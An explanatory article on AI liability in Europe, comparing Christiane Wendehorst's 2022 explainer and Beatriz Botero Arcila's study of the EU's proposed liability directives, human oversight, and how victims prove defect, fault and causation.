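# AI liability in Europe: Beatriz Botero Arcila's study and the Ada Lovelace Institute's explainer

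## Who wrote what on AI liability in Europe?

AI liability is the law on who pays when an artificial intelligence system injures someone, damages property or leads to unlawful treatment such as discrimination. Most of this law in the European Union is national. In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two directives (laws that each member state must write into its own legal system) to adapt liability rules to AI. Two publications about this effort have nearly the same title.

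Christiane Wendehorst, professor of civil law at the University of Vienna, wrote *AI liability in Europe: anticipating the EU AI Liability Directive* (2022), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI. Beatriz Botero Arcila wrote a separate academic study, which came out later from a different publisher. It cites Wendehorst's explainer but addresses a different question.

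Botero Arcila is an assistant professor at Sciences Po Law School in Paris and a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the Policing Project's profile *Beatriz Botero Arcila*. She teaches and writes on law and technology, and her interests include AI liability, open data and the use of digital technology in cities.

Botero Arcila's study went through several versions. The subtitle of a working paper, *AI Liability in Europe: The Problem of the Human in the Loop* (2023), refers to the common practice of having a person supervise an AI system or take the final decision. Her 2023 draft for We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, has a longer subtitle that adds harms to fundamental rights. The journal *Computer Law and Security Review* published the finished article in September 2024 as *AI liability in Europe*, with a new subtitle about risk regulation and human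 oversight. The conference draft quotes Wendehorst's explainer for the point that liability is harder for the EU to regulate than product safety, because the member states already have sophisticated liability rules. It draws more often on a handbook chapter that Wendehorst published the same year.

### Fault, strict and product liability

A person who sues for damages asks a court to make whoever caused their loss bear it, and the court needs a reason to do so. Under fault liability, the general rule in most European countries, the reason is the defendant's own bad conduct. The victim has to prove that an interest protected by law was damaged, that the defendant acted intentionally or negligently, and that the damage would not have happened without that conduct.

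Strict liability does not require fault. From the nineteenth century onwards, legislators introduced it for new technologies such as trains and motor vehicles, reasoning that whoever benefits from a dangerous activity should bear the costs of its accidents, even after taking every care. The victim still has to show that the activity caused the harm. The defendant's main defence is force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted. Under the related rule of vicarious liability, an employer that has done nothing wrong is still liable for harm caused by an employee who fell short of the required standard of conduct.

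Product liability makes a producer pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the producer was not at fault. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The EU harmonised product liability law in 1985, with physical goods in mind, and lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether software sold on its own counts as a product.

### Why AI harm is hard to prove

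Botero Arcila's draft traces the victim's difficulties to three properties of AI systems, which the Commission also named: opacity, complexity and autonomy.

Opacity means that people affected by an output rarely know how the system arrived at it. Sometimes the cause is corporate secrecy, which a court order can deal with. But a machine-learning model may also weigh tens of thousands of features in a way that matches no human reasoning, and then even its developers may be unable to explain a result. Botero Arcila illustrates the problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to pick out benefit claims at high risk of being false. It became apparent only around 2019 that the system was flagging many parents with dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims could not see why the score was high, and parents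 who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. Such a family would struggle with even the first element of a legal claim, because authorities adjust benefits every day and nothing about one letter shows that the decision behind it was discriminatory.

Complexity makes it hard to find the right defendant. When a partly automated car hits a kerb, the cause may be the car's design, bad data, a flawed software update or an inattentive driver. One company may have built the car, another the driving software and a third the maps. The product also keeps changing after the sale, through updates and data feeds. Because the industry has few settled standards of care, a victim who identifies the responsible firm may still be unable to say what a careful firm would have done.

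In this literature, autonomy means that a system performs tasks without anyone having defined each step, and so can produce outputs that nobody explicitly programmed. It does not imply that the system has a will of its own. Autonomy complicates negligence, because it is harder to establish whether the maker should have foreseen the output, and causation, because the harmful output may not trace back to any one person's decision.

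In its proposal for the first of the two directives, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission argued that these problems could mean high up-front costs and longer proceedings, and that some victims would not bring a claim at all. Its public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions overwhelmingly agreed that victims needed help with proof, while businesses were more cautious. These are opinions about what would happen in court, and Wendehorst was less sure that judges would be unable to deal with the problems.

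### What the three EU laws set out to do

The AI Act applies before harm occurs. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. Providers, who develop systems and put them on the market, must manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, also have duties. The Act does not give injured people a right to damages. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was meant to make each country's existing fault rules easier for them to use, through court-ordered disclosure and rebuttable presumptions, for any type of victim and any type of damage. The revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD) updates the 1985 rules on producers and explicitly treats software as a product.

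Only one of the two liability proposals became law. The EU adopted the revised PLD in October 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Commission dropped the AILD, then formally withdrew it in October 2025 through its notice *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Much of what Wendehorst anticipated and Botero Arcila analysed therefore never became law.

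### Wendehorst's argument, written before the proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute put the web edition of *Expert explainer* online on 22 September 2022, six days before the Commission published its proposals. Wendehorst had no text to analyse yet, so she weighs options and predicts which of them the Commission would choose. She had the questions from the Commission's consultation and had long known the subject, having co-written the 2019 report of the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies.

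Wendehorst sets a modest standard, writing that scholars have argued for centuries over who should bear a loss, but that most would agree AI should not leave injured people worse off than before. Preventing that is the main reason she gives for the EU to act, and she adds four others. Private claims could help enforce the AI Act, a visible safety net would raise public trust, a uniform law would spare businesses from dealing with different rules in each country, and countries elsewhere tend to copy EU regulation (the "Brussels effect"). Not all of these reasons favour victims. A directive designed to protect businesses from strict national courts might forbid member states from being more generous to victims, and Wendehorst points out that some of the pressure for a European law came from those seeking such protection.

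Does AI in fact leave people worse off? Wendehorst works through three cases and gets three different answers.

Victims of car accidents get paid whether a person was driving or the car was fully self-driving. In the vast majority of EU countries, the owner of a vehicle is strictly liable for the deaths, injuries and property damage it causes. Insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. In the United Kingdom, liability for road accidents still depends on fault, but a 2018 statute requires insurers to cover harm from self-driving vehicles. Whether owners or manufacturers should pay for the insurance is still disputed.

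A robot lawnmower that runs over a child's feet is a harder case. If a gardener had done it, negligence would be easy to show, and the gardener's employer might have to pay as well. A robot cannot be liable, and many courts refuse to extend vicarious liability from employees to machines. The family therefore has to show that the owner was careless, for instance that the owner used the mower for a job it was not designed for, failed to watch it or skipped a software update. If the owner was careful, the family can turn to the producer, but then it has to prove a defect. Wendehorst calls this the textbook situation in which a victim may go uncompensated because an AI system, rather than a human, caused the harm.

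In the third case, a bank's flawed credit-scoring system refuses a customer a loan, and the customer has to sell a business below its market price to get cash. Alternatively, the system relies on data that correlate strongly with ethnicity, so the refusal amounts to discrimination, whether or not the customer loses money. Neither version involves physical injury or property damage. Lawyers call the financial loss in the first version pure economic loss. Wendehorst's handbook chapter, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the term with two examples. A hospital bill after medical AI has caused a botched operation is not pure economic loss, because it follows from an injury, but the money a consumer loses when AI manipulates them into overpaying is.

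Here the customer may have no claim at all. Under many European legal systems, the bank is liable if it or one of its human employees was at fault, but it can answer that it bought the system from a recognised company and used it properly. The customer can't claim against the producer either, because product liability normally covers only injury and property damage. The revised PLD adds the loss of private data, which would not help this customer. Wendehorst calls this an "accountability gap", in which a bank that would have had to pay for a clerk's mistake can "hide behind the AI".

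### Three options for accidents

The consultation was mostly about accidents like the one with the lawnmower, and Wendehorst sorts its ideas into three options.

The most far-reaching option is strict liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance, which would treat the lawnmower like the car. The operator would be liable even if the lawnmower was perfectly maintained. She objects to the scope of such a rule. Operators need to know whether it applies to them, and the machines most likely to hurt people, such as cars, trains and aircraft, are already under strict liability in most member states. That leaves little besides lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones. She asks whether so few devices justify a new regime when legislators could extend the existing laws on vehicles or aircraft.

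A milder option would make a defect easier to prove. A court could infer one whenever an AI-enabled product clearly malfunctions, and could count a producer's refusal to hand over technical data against it. Wendehorst doubts that proving a defect is as hard as the Commission feared. She thinks a judge would be unlikely to demand an analysis of a cleaning robot's code if the robot suddenly knocked somebody down, and courts already have doctrines of prima facie evidence for accidents that themselves suggest a defect. She still sees value in an explicit rule because it would remove the uncertainty, and the revised PLD now contains one for obvious malfunctions.

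The third option would ease the proof of fault, for example by making the operator show that it took proper care. The owner of the mower would have to prove that it came from a reliable provider, that it was doing the job it was built for, and that trained staff supervised and maintained it. If the owner had skipped an update, they would also have to prove that the update would not have prevented the accident. This would give companies another reason to obey the AI Act and keep records. It could be harsh on private owners, since few people can document every update. It would also leave the accountability gap open, because an operator with good records would still avoid liability.

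### Treating the system like an employee

For the credit-scoring case, Wendehorst favours a remedy that was not in the consultation. The law would attribute an AI system's malfunction to whoever deploys it, just as it attributes an employee's failings to a company. The bank would then be liable for its scoring system to the same extent as for a negligent clerk. In her words, the message would be that "you cannot escape liability by deploying AI in lieu of employing a human". The 2019 expert group and Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which she had co-chaired, had both proposed this.

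The rule is appealing because it changes so little. It creates no new kind of damage and leaves each country's law on employers as it is. But its effect depends heavily on the meaning of "malfunction", which the explainer does not define. A court can judge a clerk by asking what a careful clerk would have done. When a model turns down a sound applicant, the court has to decide whether to compare it with a careful clerk or with the error rate of comparable models. A system that makes fewer mistakes than people do will still make some, and the victims will want to know whether those mistakes count as malfunctions.

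Wendehorst thought the idea had little chance. She suspected the Commission was reluctant because the harms in question spanned consumer protection, data protection and discrimination law, and so involved too many of its departments. With Europe close to an economic crisis, she expected something limited and cautious, such as common rules on the proof of fault.

Botero Arcila was largely right about the AI Liability Directive (AILD). It used rebuttable presumptions, which the Commission called "the least interventionist tool", and left strict liability to a later review. It went further than she had expected in one respect, because it covered any type of damage and not only damage from accidents. But it kept the national conditions for liability, so a bank that was not at fault under national law would still have owed its customer nothing.

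### Botero Arcila's question

Botero Arcila's 2024 article, written while the proposals were under consideration, examines whether they complement the AI Act and how they deal with human oversight. Safety rules reduce harm but don't eliminate it, so somebody has to compensate the people who are still harmed. They may also leave some of the parties with too little reason to take precautions. The article takes a law and economics approach, which means assessing a liability rule largely by the incentives it creates for those best placed to prevent the harm.

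Botero Arcila pays far more attention to human oversight than Wendehorst does, whose examples include a lawnmower that runs on its own and a scoring system that replaces a clerk. In many real systems, a person stands between the output and the harm, and the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Botero Arcila cites American research which found that courts tend to hold the human in the loop liable rather than the company that designed or deployed the system.

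One of her examples is an American case about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot swerved into a kerb, and the airbag fractured the jaw of the driver, Justine Hsu. A jury awarded her nothing. One juror said Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself, and blamed the accident on her distraction. Her lawyer said the signal to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before the impact. Research on automation has found that people who supervise a machine tend to lose concentration and defer to it, which gives some reason to doubt that drivers in Hsu's position can follow such warnings. If a supervisor could not realistically have stepped in, holding them liable is unfair and does little to prevent the next accident.

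A human supervisor would also complicate Wendehorst's bank example. If a loan officer signs off on every score, existing law makes the bank liable for the officer's actions only if the officer was careless, and an officer who followed a plausible score may not have been. The employee-style rule would make the bank liable for the score itself. The Commission did not propose that rule, so Botero Arcila examined what a victim could achieve with the tools it did propose.

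## How would the two directives help a victim prove a case?

Suppose a partly automated car hits a kerb and injures its driver, and a screening tool rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity. The two victims would have relied on different directives. The driver has a physical injury caused by a product, so under the revised PLD she could sue the maker without showing that anyone was careless. The applicant has no injury or damaged property, so she would have needed to claim under her country's fault rules, and the AILD would have helped her with the evidence. Botero Arcila's 2023 draft covers both routes as the Commission first proposed them.

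### Proving a defect under the revised PLD

The proposal covers software, including software sold on its own, and digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as the navigation service in an autonomous vehicle. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "the public at large is entitled to expect". The test is objective, so one buyer's unusual hopes or fears don't matter. A court considers the instructions, the foreseeable uses and misuses, the safety rules for that type of product, and the effect of anything the system learns after the sale. It can also find a product defective because another from the same production series has already been proved defective. That could matter a good deal for software, since every copy of a version is normally the same.

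The proposal also makes it easier to choose a defendant. If the fault lies in driving software that a carmaker bought from another firm, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can divide the cost between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

Once the victim has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This disclosure duty applies to all products, not only high-risk systems. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by releasing redacted documents. The defendant may have to compile a new document from the material it holds, which is useful when that material is millions of lines of logs.

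Even with the documents, a victim may be unable to show exactly what went wrong. The proposal therefore adds several rebuttable presumptions. A court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the victim shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, which includes lacking a logging function that the law requires; or
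- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. A broader rule applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim has to argue that this difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. The victim then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage, and the court can presume the rest. The Commission had AI in mind, and its examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that a victim could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

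Producers can defend themselves by proving that they never put the product on the market, that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, or that the defect resulted from complying with mandatory rules. They can also use the development risk defence by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. This suited software makers well, because their products keep changing after they are sold. The proposal removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer is not liable if it supplies an update and the owner does not install it.

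### Proving fault under the AILD

The rejected applicant's case shows how the AILD would have changed the rules on evidence. Her claim concerns a high-risk system, so technical documentation should exist, but the AI Act gives her no right to see it. The example assumes that the tool rejected her automatically, because the AILD might not have applied if a recruiter had made the decision on the tool's advice.

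Under Article 3, she would first ask the provider or the employer for the relevant evidence. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure before suing anyone, as long as she presented enough to make a claim plausible. She could then find out whether she had a case, and against whom, before paying for a lawsuit. If she had already sued, she would have to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant before the court would order disclosure. The court could also order the defendant to preserve records.

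If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence during the lawsuit, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Refusing the victim's first, private request would not trigger this presumption. A company with something to hide would therefore have little reason to cooperate until a judge became involved.

Article 4 deals with causation, which in an AI case has two links. The defendant's carelessness has to affect the system's output, and the output has to cause the damage. The draft describes the presumption as covering the whole distance from fault to damage, but the Commission's text covers only the link between fault and output. A court would presume that link if three conditions were met:

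1. The victim has proved fault, or the court has presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the output.
3. The victim has proved that the output led to the damage.

The second condition rules out purely administrative failings, such as not filing a form with the authorities, which probably wouldn't contribute to an accident. If a deployer uses a system outside the area where it is allowed to operate and an accident happens there, the breach probably contributed.

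A provider of a high-risk system would be at fault only if it breached the AI Act's rules on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, security or the correction of known problems. If the applicant showed that the provider had trained its tool on unrepresentative data, the court could presume that this led to her rejection, and the provider would have to show otherwise. A deployer would be at fault if it ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data.

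For systems that are not high-risk, Article 3 would give no access to evidence, and the presumption of causation would apply only if the court thought the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. Even for high-risk systems, the defendant could defeat the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. A victim who obtained good documentation might therefore lose the presumption and have to prove causation from that documentation.

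| | Revised PLD, as proposed | AILD, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Defective product | Fault under national law |
| Possible defendants | Manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including providers and deployers |
| Damage covered | Injury, property damage and loss of data | Any damage that national law compensates |
| Court-ordered disclosure | Any product, once the victim has sued | High-risk systems only, but possible before suing |
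| If the defendant disobeys | Court presumes a defect | Court presumes a breach of duty |
| Presumption of causation | From the defect to the damage | From the fault to the system's output |
| More generous national rules | Not allowed, with some exceptions | Allowed |

The two columns may look further apart than they are. In *The European AI liability directives*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) argued that the contrast between a fault-based AILD and a supposedly strict revised PLD is fictional. His argument has some merit. A court deciding how much safety people may expect from driving software has to ask what a responsible maker would have built, which is much the same question as in a negligence case. The development risk defence brings the two regimes closer still. But the driver still has an advantage over the applicant, because she only has to criticise the product, not the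 company's behaviour.

### The Gauss example

To test the rules, Botero Arcila imagines an accident much like Justine Hsu's, involving a fictional carmaker called Gauss. A driver is legally using the car's autopilot in a European city when the car swerves into a kerb and injures her. The software had encountered a situation it did not recognise and alerted her to take control less than a second before the impact. Gauss says that the software worked correctly and that the company had warned drivers to be ready to take over at any moment.

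The draft assumes that the AI Act and both directives are in force and that no special rules for road accidents apply. It also treats the autopilot as a high-risk system with all the usual duties. Vehicles are actually exempt from the AI Act's core obligations, but Botero Arcila assumes that future vehicle rules will be equivalent.

The driver can use the revised PLD, and her injury is easy to prove, so the dispute is about whether the product was defective. Her best argument is that an ordinary motorist cannot be expected to take over in under a second. The AI Act's oversight requirement supports her because it requires designers to account for people's tendency to rely too much on machines.

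She can then ask the court to order disclosure of the technical documentation, the design of the handover and the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the legal requirements. Botero Arcila expects much to depend on this assessment. If the handover meets the official standard, she will find it hard to argue that the public is entitled to something safer, but if it doesn't, the law supports her claim. A good standard might rule out such a short handover, so the people who write the standards may in effect decide many of these cases in advance.

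Gauss can still argue that the driver was distracted. If she was at fault, the directive lets the court reduce her compensation or refuse it entirely, though Botero Arcila thinks the court would probably only reduce it. If she did nothing wrong and could not react in time, there is no reason to reduce her compensation.

The jury that awarded Hsu nothing in 2023 found, according to the draft, that Autopilot had not malfunctioned. That finding would not settle the matter under the revised PLD, because software can do exactly what its designers intended and still be defective if what they intended was unsafe. A European claimant in Hsu's position could therefore accept that the autopilot worked as designed and argue that the design of the handover was defective. She might still lose, because the maker's warnings affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, and a judge might be as unsympathetic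 to a distracted driver as the jury was.

Since then, a California jury has cleared Tesla over a fatal crash, in October 2023, and a Florida jury has found it one-third responsible for another, in August 2025. The Florida victims were bystanders, and the jury put the rest of the blame on the driver. Under the revised PLD, a driver's fault does not reduce a producer's liability to bystanders, so if a European court found the car defective, they could recover their full compensation from the carmaker. At one point the draft wrongly suggests that a third party's fault can reduce the producer's liability. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can do so.

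### Where the draft misreads the presumptions

The Gauss example also contains a more important slip. Botero Arcila writes that if the car fails the safety standards, "causality will be presumed", but under the proposal the court would presume a defect. She states this rule correctly elsewhere in the draft. In another passage, she also misstates the presumption of causation, writing that a court presumes a defect when a product is already defective and the damage is typical of it. That rule would be circular, and the court actually presumes causation at that point.

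In the Gauss case, the driver would probably benefit from both presumptions. The breach of the handover standard would point to a defect, and a crash immediately after a late handover is typical of that defect. If the car had instead failed a braking standard, and the brakes had played no part in the swerve, the court might presume that the car was defective, but the driver would still have to connect the brakes to her injury. If courts automatically presumed causation from any breach of the rules, Gauss would have to disprove a connection that nobody had shown to be plausible.

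The draft also leaves out the presumption for excessively difficult cases, in Article 9(4) of the proposal. This makes the driver's position look worse than it is. Suppose Gauss produces a flawless conformity assessment and thousands of pages of documentation, but the driver's expert still cannot explain why the software swerved. In the draft's account, she has little left except the general argument about what the public may expect. Under Article 9(4), she could argue that the system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and then show only that a defect was likely. She would still need evidence for that, perhaps from similar crashes or tests of the car. The rule does not depend on the AI Act's risk categories, so it could also help people harmed by products with less documentation.

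These mistakes are in an unfinished conference paper, one section of which is a bracketed note beginning "Still thinking about this", and may not appear in Botero Arcila's 2024 article. They affect her conclusions about how much the revised PLD helps victims, but not her observation that the driver's case may depend on the standard for the handover.

### The rules that became law

The adopted EU directive (2024/2853) keeps the structure of the proposal, but its main provisions each come one article later. Disclosure is in Article 9, the burden of proof in Article 10 and the defences in Article 11.

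Under Article 9, a victim must still present a plausible claim before obtaining evidence. A defendant that shows a need for evidence can now obtain it from the victim too, so a carmaker might ask for the driver's phone records. The victim also benefits because the court can require the defendant to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form. The article does not change national rules on disclosure before trial, and since the AILD never became law, a victim who wants documents before suing depends on those rules.

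Article 10 keeps the proposed rules on proof. Article 10(1) sets out the victim's basic burden of proof, Article 10(2) the three grounds for presuming a defect, and Article 10(3) the presumption of causation. The presumption missing from the draft is now in Article 10(4), and Article 10(5) lets the defendant rebut any of these presumptions.

The new definition of a defect would help the driver of the Gauss. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. If the law set a minimum time for a handover and the car did not provide it, she could argue that this alone made the car defective, without needing a presumption. Article 6 also allows compensation for non-material losses that result from an injury, such as pain and suffering, where national law provides for it. The proposal covered only material losses.

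Victims should also have less doubt about whom to sue. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice about the directive's publication in 2024, cites a recital under which the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Article 15 prevents companies from excluding or limiting their liability to victims by contract, so a carmaker could not use its customer terms to avoid a claim.

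The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but victims could not use it from that date. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The cut-off of 8 December 2026 applies to the date the product reached the market or entered service, not the date of the accident. If a car that went on sale in 2025 crashes in 2027, the 1985 directive still applies.

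Some summaries give a slightly different date. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* applies the new rules to products that first go on sale after 9 December 2026. The old directive covers only products from before that date, so under this wording neither law would cover products that first went on sale on 9 December. The EU closed this gap by correcting the directive in May 2026.

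National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless the directive allows it. One important exception is the development risk defence. Under Article 18, a country can keep existing rules that deny producers this defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can also introduce new rules of this kind for specific types of product if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. If an AI system fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the victim may therefore win in one member state and lose in another.

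## Where did Botero Arcila find victims still unprotected?

Botero Arcila found that the proposed rules on evidence would have left victims poorly protected if the system was opaque but not high-risk, if a person made the final decision, or if a violation of their rights caused no damage that a court would compensate. The rules would have worked best for someone harmed by a high-risk system that acted on its own and caused a measurable loss.

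These findings and her proposed remedies come from her 2023 draft, which relied on the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act. Parts of that version changed before the Act became law. Parliament's version imposed documentation duties on the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and the final Act gives them a different set of duties. Parliament's version also required that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, while the final Act requires providers to make such oversight possible and deployers to assign competent people to it.

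### Opaque systems that are not high-risk

Suppose a car insurer's pricing model charges customers from one ethnic group more. The AI Act treats insurance pricing as high-risk only for life and health policies, a limit Hacker criticises. The insurer therefore has no duty under the Act to document how the model works or to keep logs. The AILD would not have given an affected customer court-ordered disclosure either. She would have had to prove that the model discriminated, even though nobody outside the company could inspect it.

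A victim with a claim under the revised PLD is better off, because courts can order disclosure for any product. But a company that never had to keep records may have little to hand over, and there may be no official standard to compare its product with.

Botero Arcila accepts that the high-risk list is a good proxy for the systems most likely to cause harm, but she argues that a regulator's reasons for setting priorities do not justify giving some victims a weaker remedy. Hacker makes the same point with the example of an AI application that seriously harms five people in a society of one million. A regulator may reasonably decide that the overall risk is low, but those five people still need compensation.

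She proposes letting courts order disclosure for any AI system once the victim has presented a plausible claim. If the documents don't exist, a court could order the developer or deployer to explain afterwards, as far as possible, how the system operates, provided the victim gives a good reason for needing the explanation.

The Commission had limited disclosure to high-risk systems to spare other developers from having to produce records that the AI Act does not require. Hacker considers this limit futile, since the revised PLD exposes the same developers to disclosure anyway. This argument works for developers but not for deployers, such as the car insurer, because victims can't sue deployers under the revised PLD merely for using a system. Much of the new cost would fall on deployers. Competitors could also use disclosure to get at trade secrets, and claimants could use its cost to put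 pressure on small firms.

How serious these dangers are depends on how much a claimant must show first. Hacker would require only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, unless the claimant is a competitor. Almost anyone refused a loan by a bank's scoring system could meet that test. Botero Arcila's plausibility requirement protects companies better, but a victim may need the documents to make the claim plausible.

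Explanations on request would cost less than documenting every system in advance, because a company would only have to produce one in a dispute. They would also be less reliable, because the defendant would write the explanation after the lawsuit had begun, perhaps for a model it had since updated. Without logs, nobody may be able to reconstruct the decision, and some models are hard even for their developers to interpret. Explanations on request would therefore work much better if companies also had a basic duty to keep logs.

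For now, even victims of high-risk systems may lack the documents that Botero Arcila expected them to have. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The revised PLD covers new products from December 2026, so victims will be able to request disclosure about a year or more before the AI Act requires anyone to write the documents. Some other safety laws, such as those on medical devices, already require their own records.

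### When a person takes the final decision

Recital 15 of the AILD would have excluded cases where an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted. (A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps judges interpret it, but is not binding.) The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI.

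Hacker doubts this. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because a screening tool recommended it, the applicant has to show that a careful recruiter would have overridden the tool. That requires knowing what the tool displayed, how reliable it was and what the recruiter could have checked. This is harder to prove than carelessness by a recruiter who used no software.

The exclusion might have covered many cases, because the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, the same systems for which the AILD offered disclosure. Hacker warns that this could have made much of the directive obsolete. He also points to a paradox. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to ask for human intervention in certain automated decisions, but someone who used this right might have lost the AILD's help.

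Recital 15 could have been read more narrowly, so that it did not exclude every system with human oversight. A machine that acts by itself is not advising the supervisor who can stop it. Botero Arcila suggests that the recital might have excluded an autopilot that hands over control a second before a crash, but that reading seems strained, because the autopilot was steering until then. The exclusion would have mattered most for systems that recommend whom to hire, admit to a university or grant asylum. People's fundamental rights are also most at stake in these decisions.

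Botero Arcila identifies a circular problem. To get the AILD's help, victims would have had to show that the person in the loop had no effective control. The best evidence of this would have been the documents on the system's design and interface, which victims would have needed the AILD's help to obtain.

The rule could also have encouraged companies to add a human for appearance's sake. An employer could have had a recruiter click "approve" on hundreds of rejections a day and then argued that the recruiter had decided each one. Courts have some experience with this tactic under the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. Hacker cites an Amsterdam appeal court's 2023 decision on Uber drivers to support the view that only substantial human intervention counts. Judges could have read Recital 15 the same way, but an applicant would still have needed evidence of how much thought the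 recruiter gave to her case.

Botero Arcila would apply the AILD to all systems in which people and AI work together, whatever the person's role. At a minimum, she would extend the disclosure rules to these systems, so that a court could examine how the person and the system interacted. Hacker would also delete the exclusion.

### How well people supervise machines

Recital 15 assumes that a person who receives a machine's advice makes their own decision. The idea of human oversight also assumes that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. This second assumption has a long history in engineering. In 1951, the US National Research Council listed what people and machines each do better, in preparation for a national air traffic control system.

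Later research found that people and machines don't combine so neatly. People find it hard to concentrate on a monotonous task for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and when a machine takes over the routine work, the people watching it become less alert. Psychologists call this vigilance decrement. Botero Arcila also discusses automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice despite contradictory information. Time pressure and complex tasks make it worse. Some people have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and ignore even a reliable system after seeing it make a mistake.

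Botero Arcila cites a survey of 41 human oversight policies by Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy. Green sees a deeper problem with human oversight, since organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

People don't always defer to machines. When a glitch at an American child-welfare agency produced wrong risk scores, staff could often correct for it because they could see the underlying administrative records. Experiments have also found that people defer less to a machine when they expect to answer for their decisions. Hacker notes that researchers still disagree about how strong automation bias is. These findings support holding supervisors responsible in some cases, if they had the information, time and authority to step in, but they don't support the assumption in Recital 15 that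 a decision is simply human once a person has assessed the output.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how quickly a manufacturer can blame the people at the controls. Two of the planes crashed minutes after take-off, in Indonesia in late 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The model had an automated system, MCAS, to prevent stalls. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor indicated a stall, and MCAS pushed the nose down 26 times in ten minutes while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the pilots' training, yet it initially said the pilots could have prevented the accidents by following existing procedures.

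Indonesian investigators found Boeing and the American aviation regulator primarily responsible. They also criticised the airline's staff for not reporting similar faults on the plane's previous flight, and the first officer for not following a checklist that could have stopped MCAS. Boeing issued new instructions a few weeks after the Indonesian crash. According to Ethiopian investigators, the pilots of the second plane followed them but still crashed. In 2021, Boeing accepted sole liability for the second crash and agreed that the pilots were not at fault. In return, most of the families gave up any claim to punitive damages, and the process that could have revealed more internal evidence ended.

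MCAS was conventional automation, not machine learning, so the case is of little use for understanding opaque models. It is more useful as an example of how proof is gathered. Official investigators recovered the flight data and examined the system's design, far more than a rejected job applicant could expect anyone to do for her.

### Why oversight standards matter

The AI Act requires effective oversight but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A system that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, and many providers can assess their own compliance. In a lawsuit, the standard would influence what a court expects of the system's maker and the person supervising it.

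Botero Arcila therefore wants the standards to say what each party is responsible for and to take account of the supervisor's training, so that a pilot, for example, would have to meet a stricter standard than an ordinary driver. She draws on research by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who found that successful regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices relies on detailed rules for both designers and operators. She also wants courts to examine whether the interface gave the supervisor a real chance to intervene.

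She fears that nobody will be liable if the standards are poor. A manufacturer might use the revised PLD's defence of compliance with mandatory rules and argue that the law required a human supervisor, while the supervisor argues that the system made supervision impossible. Both arguments could succeed, leaving the victim with nothing.

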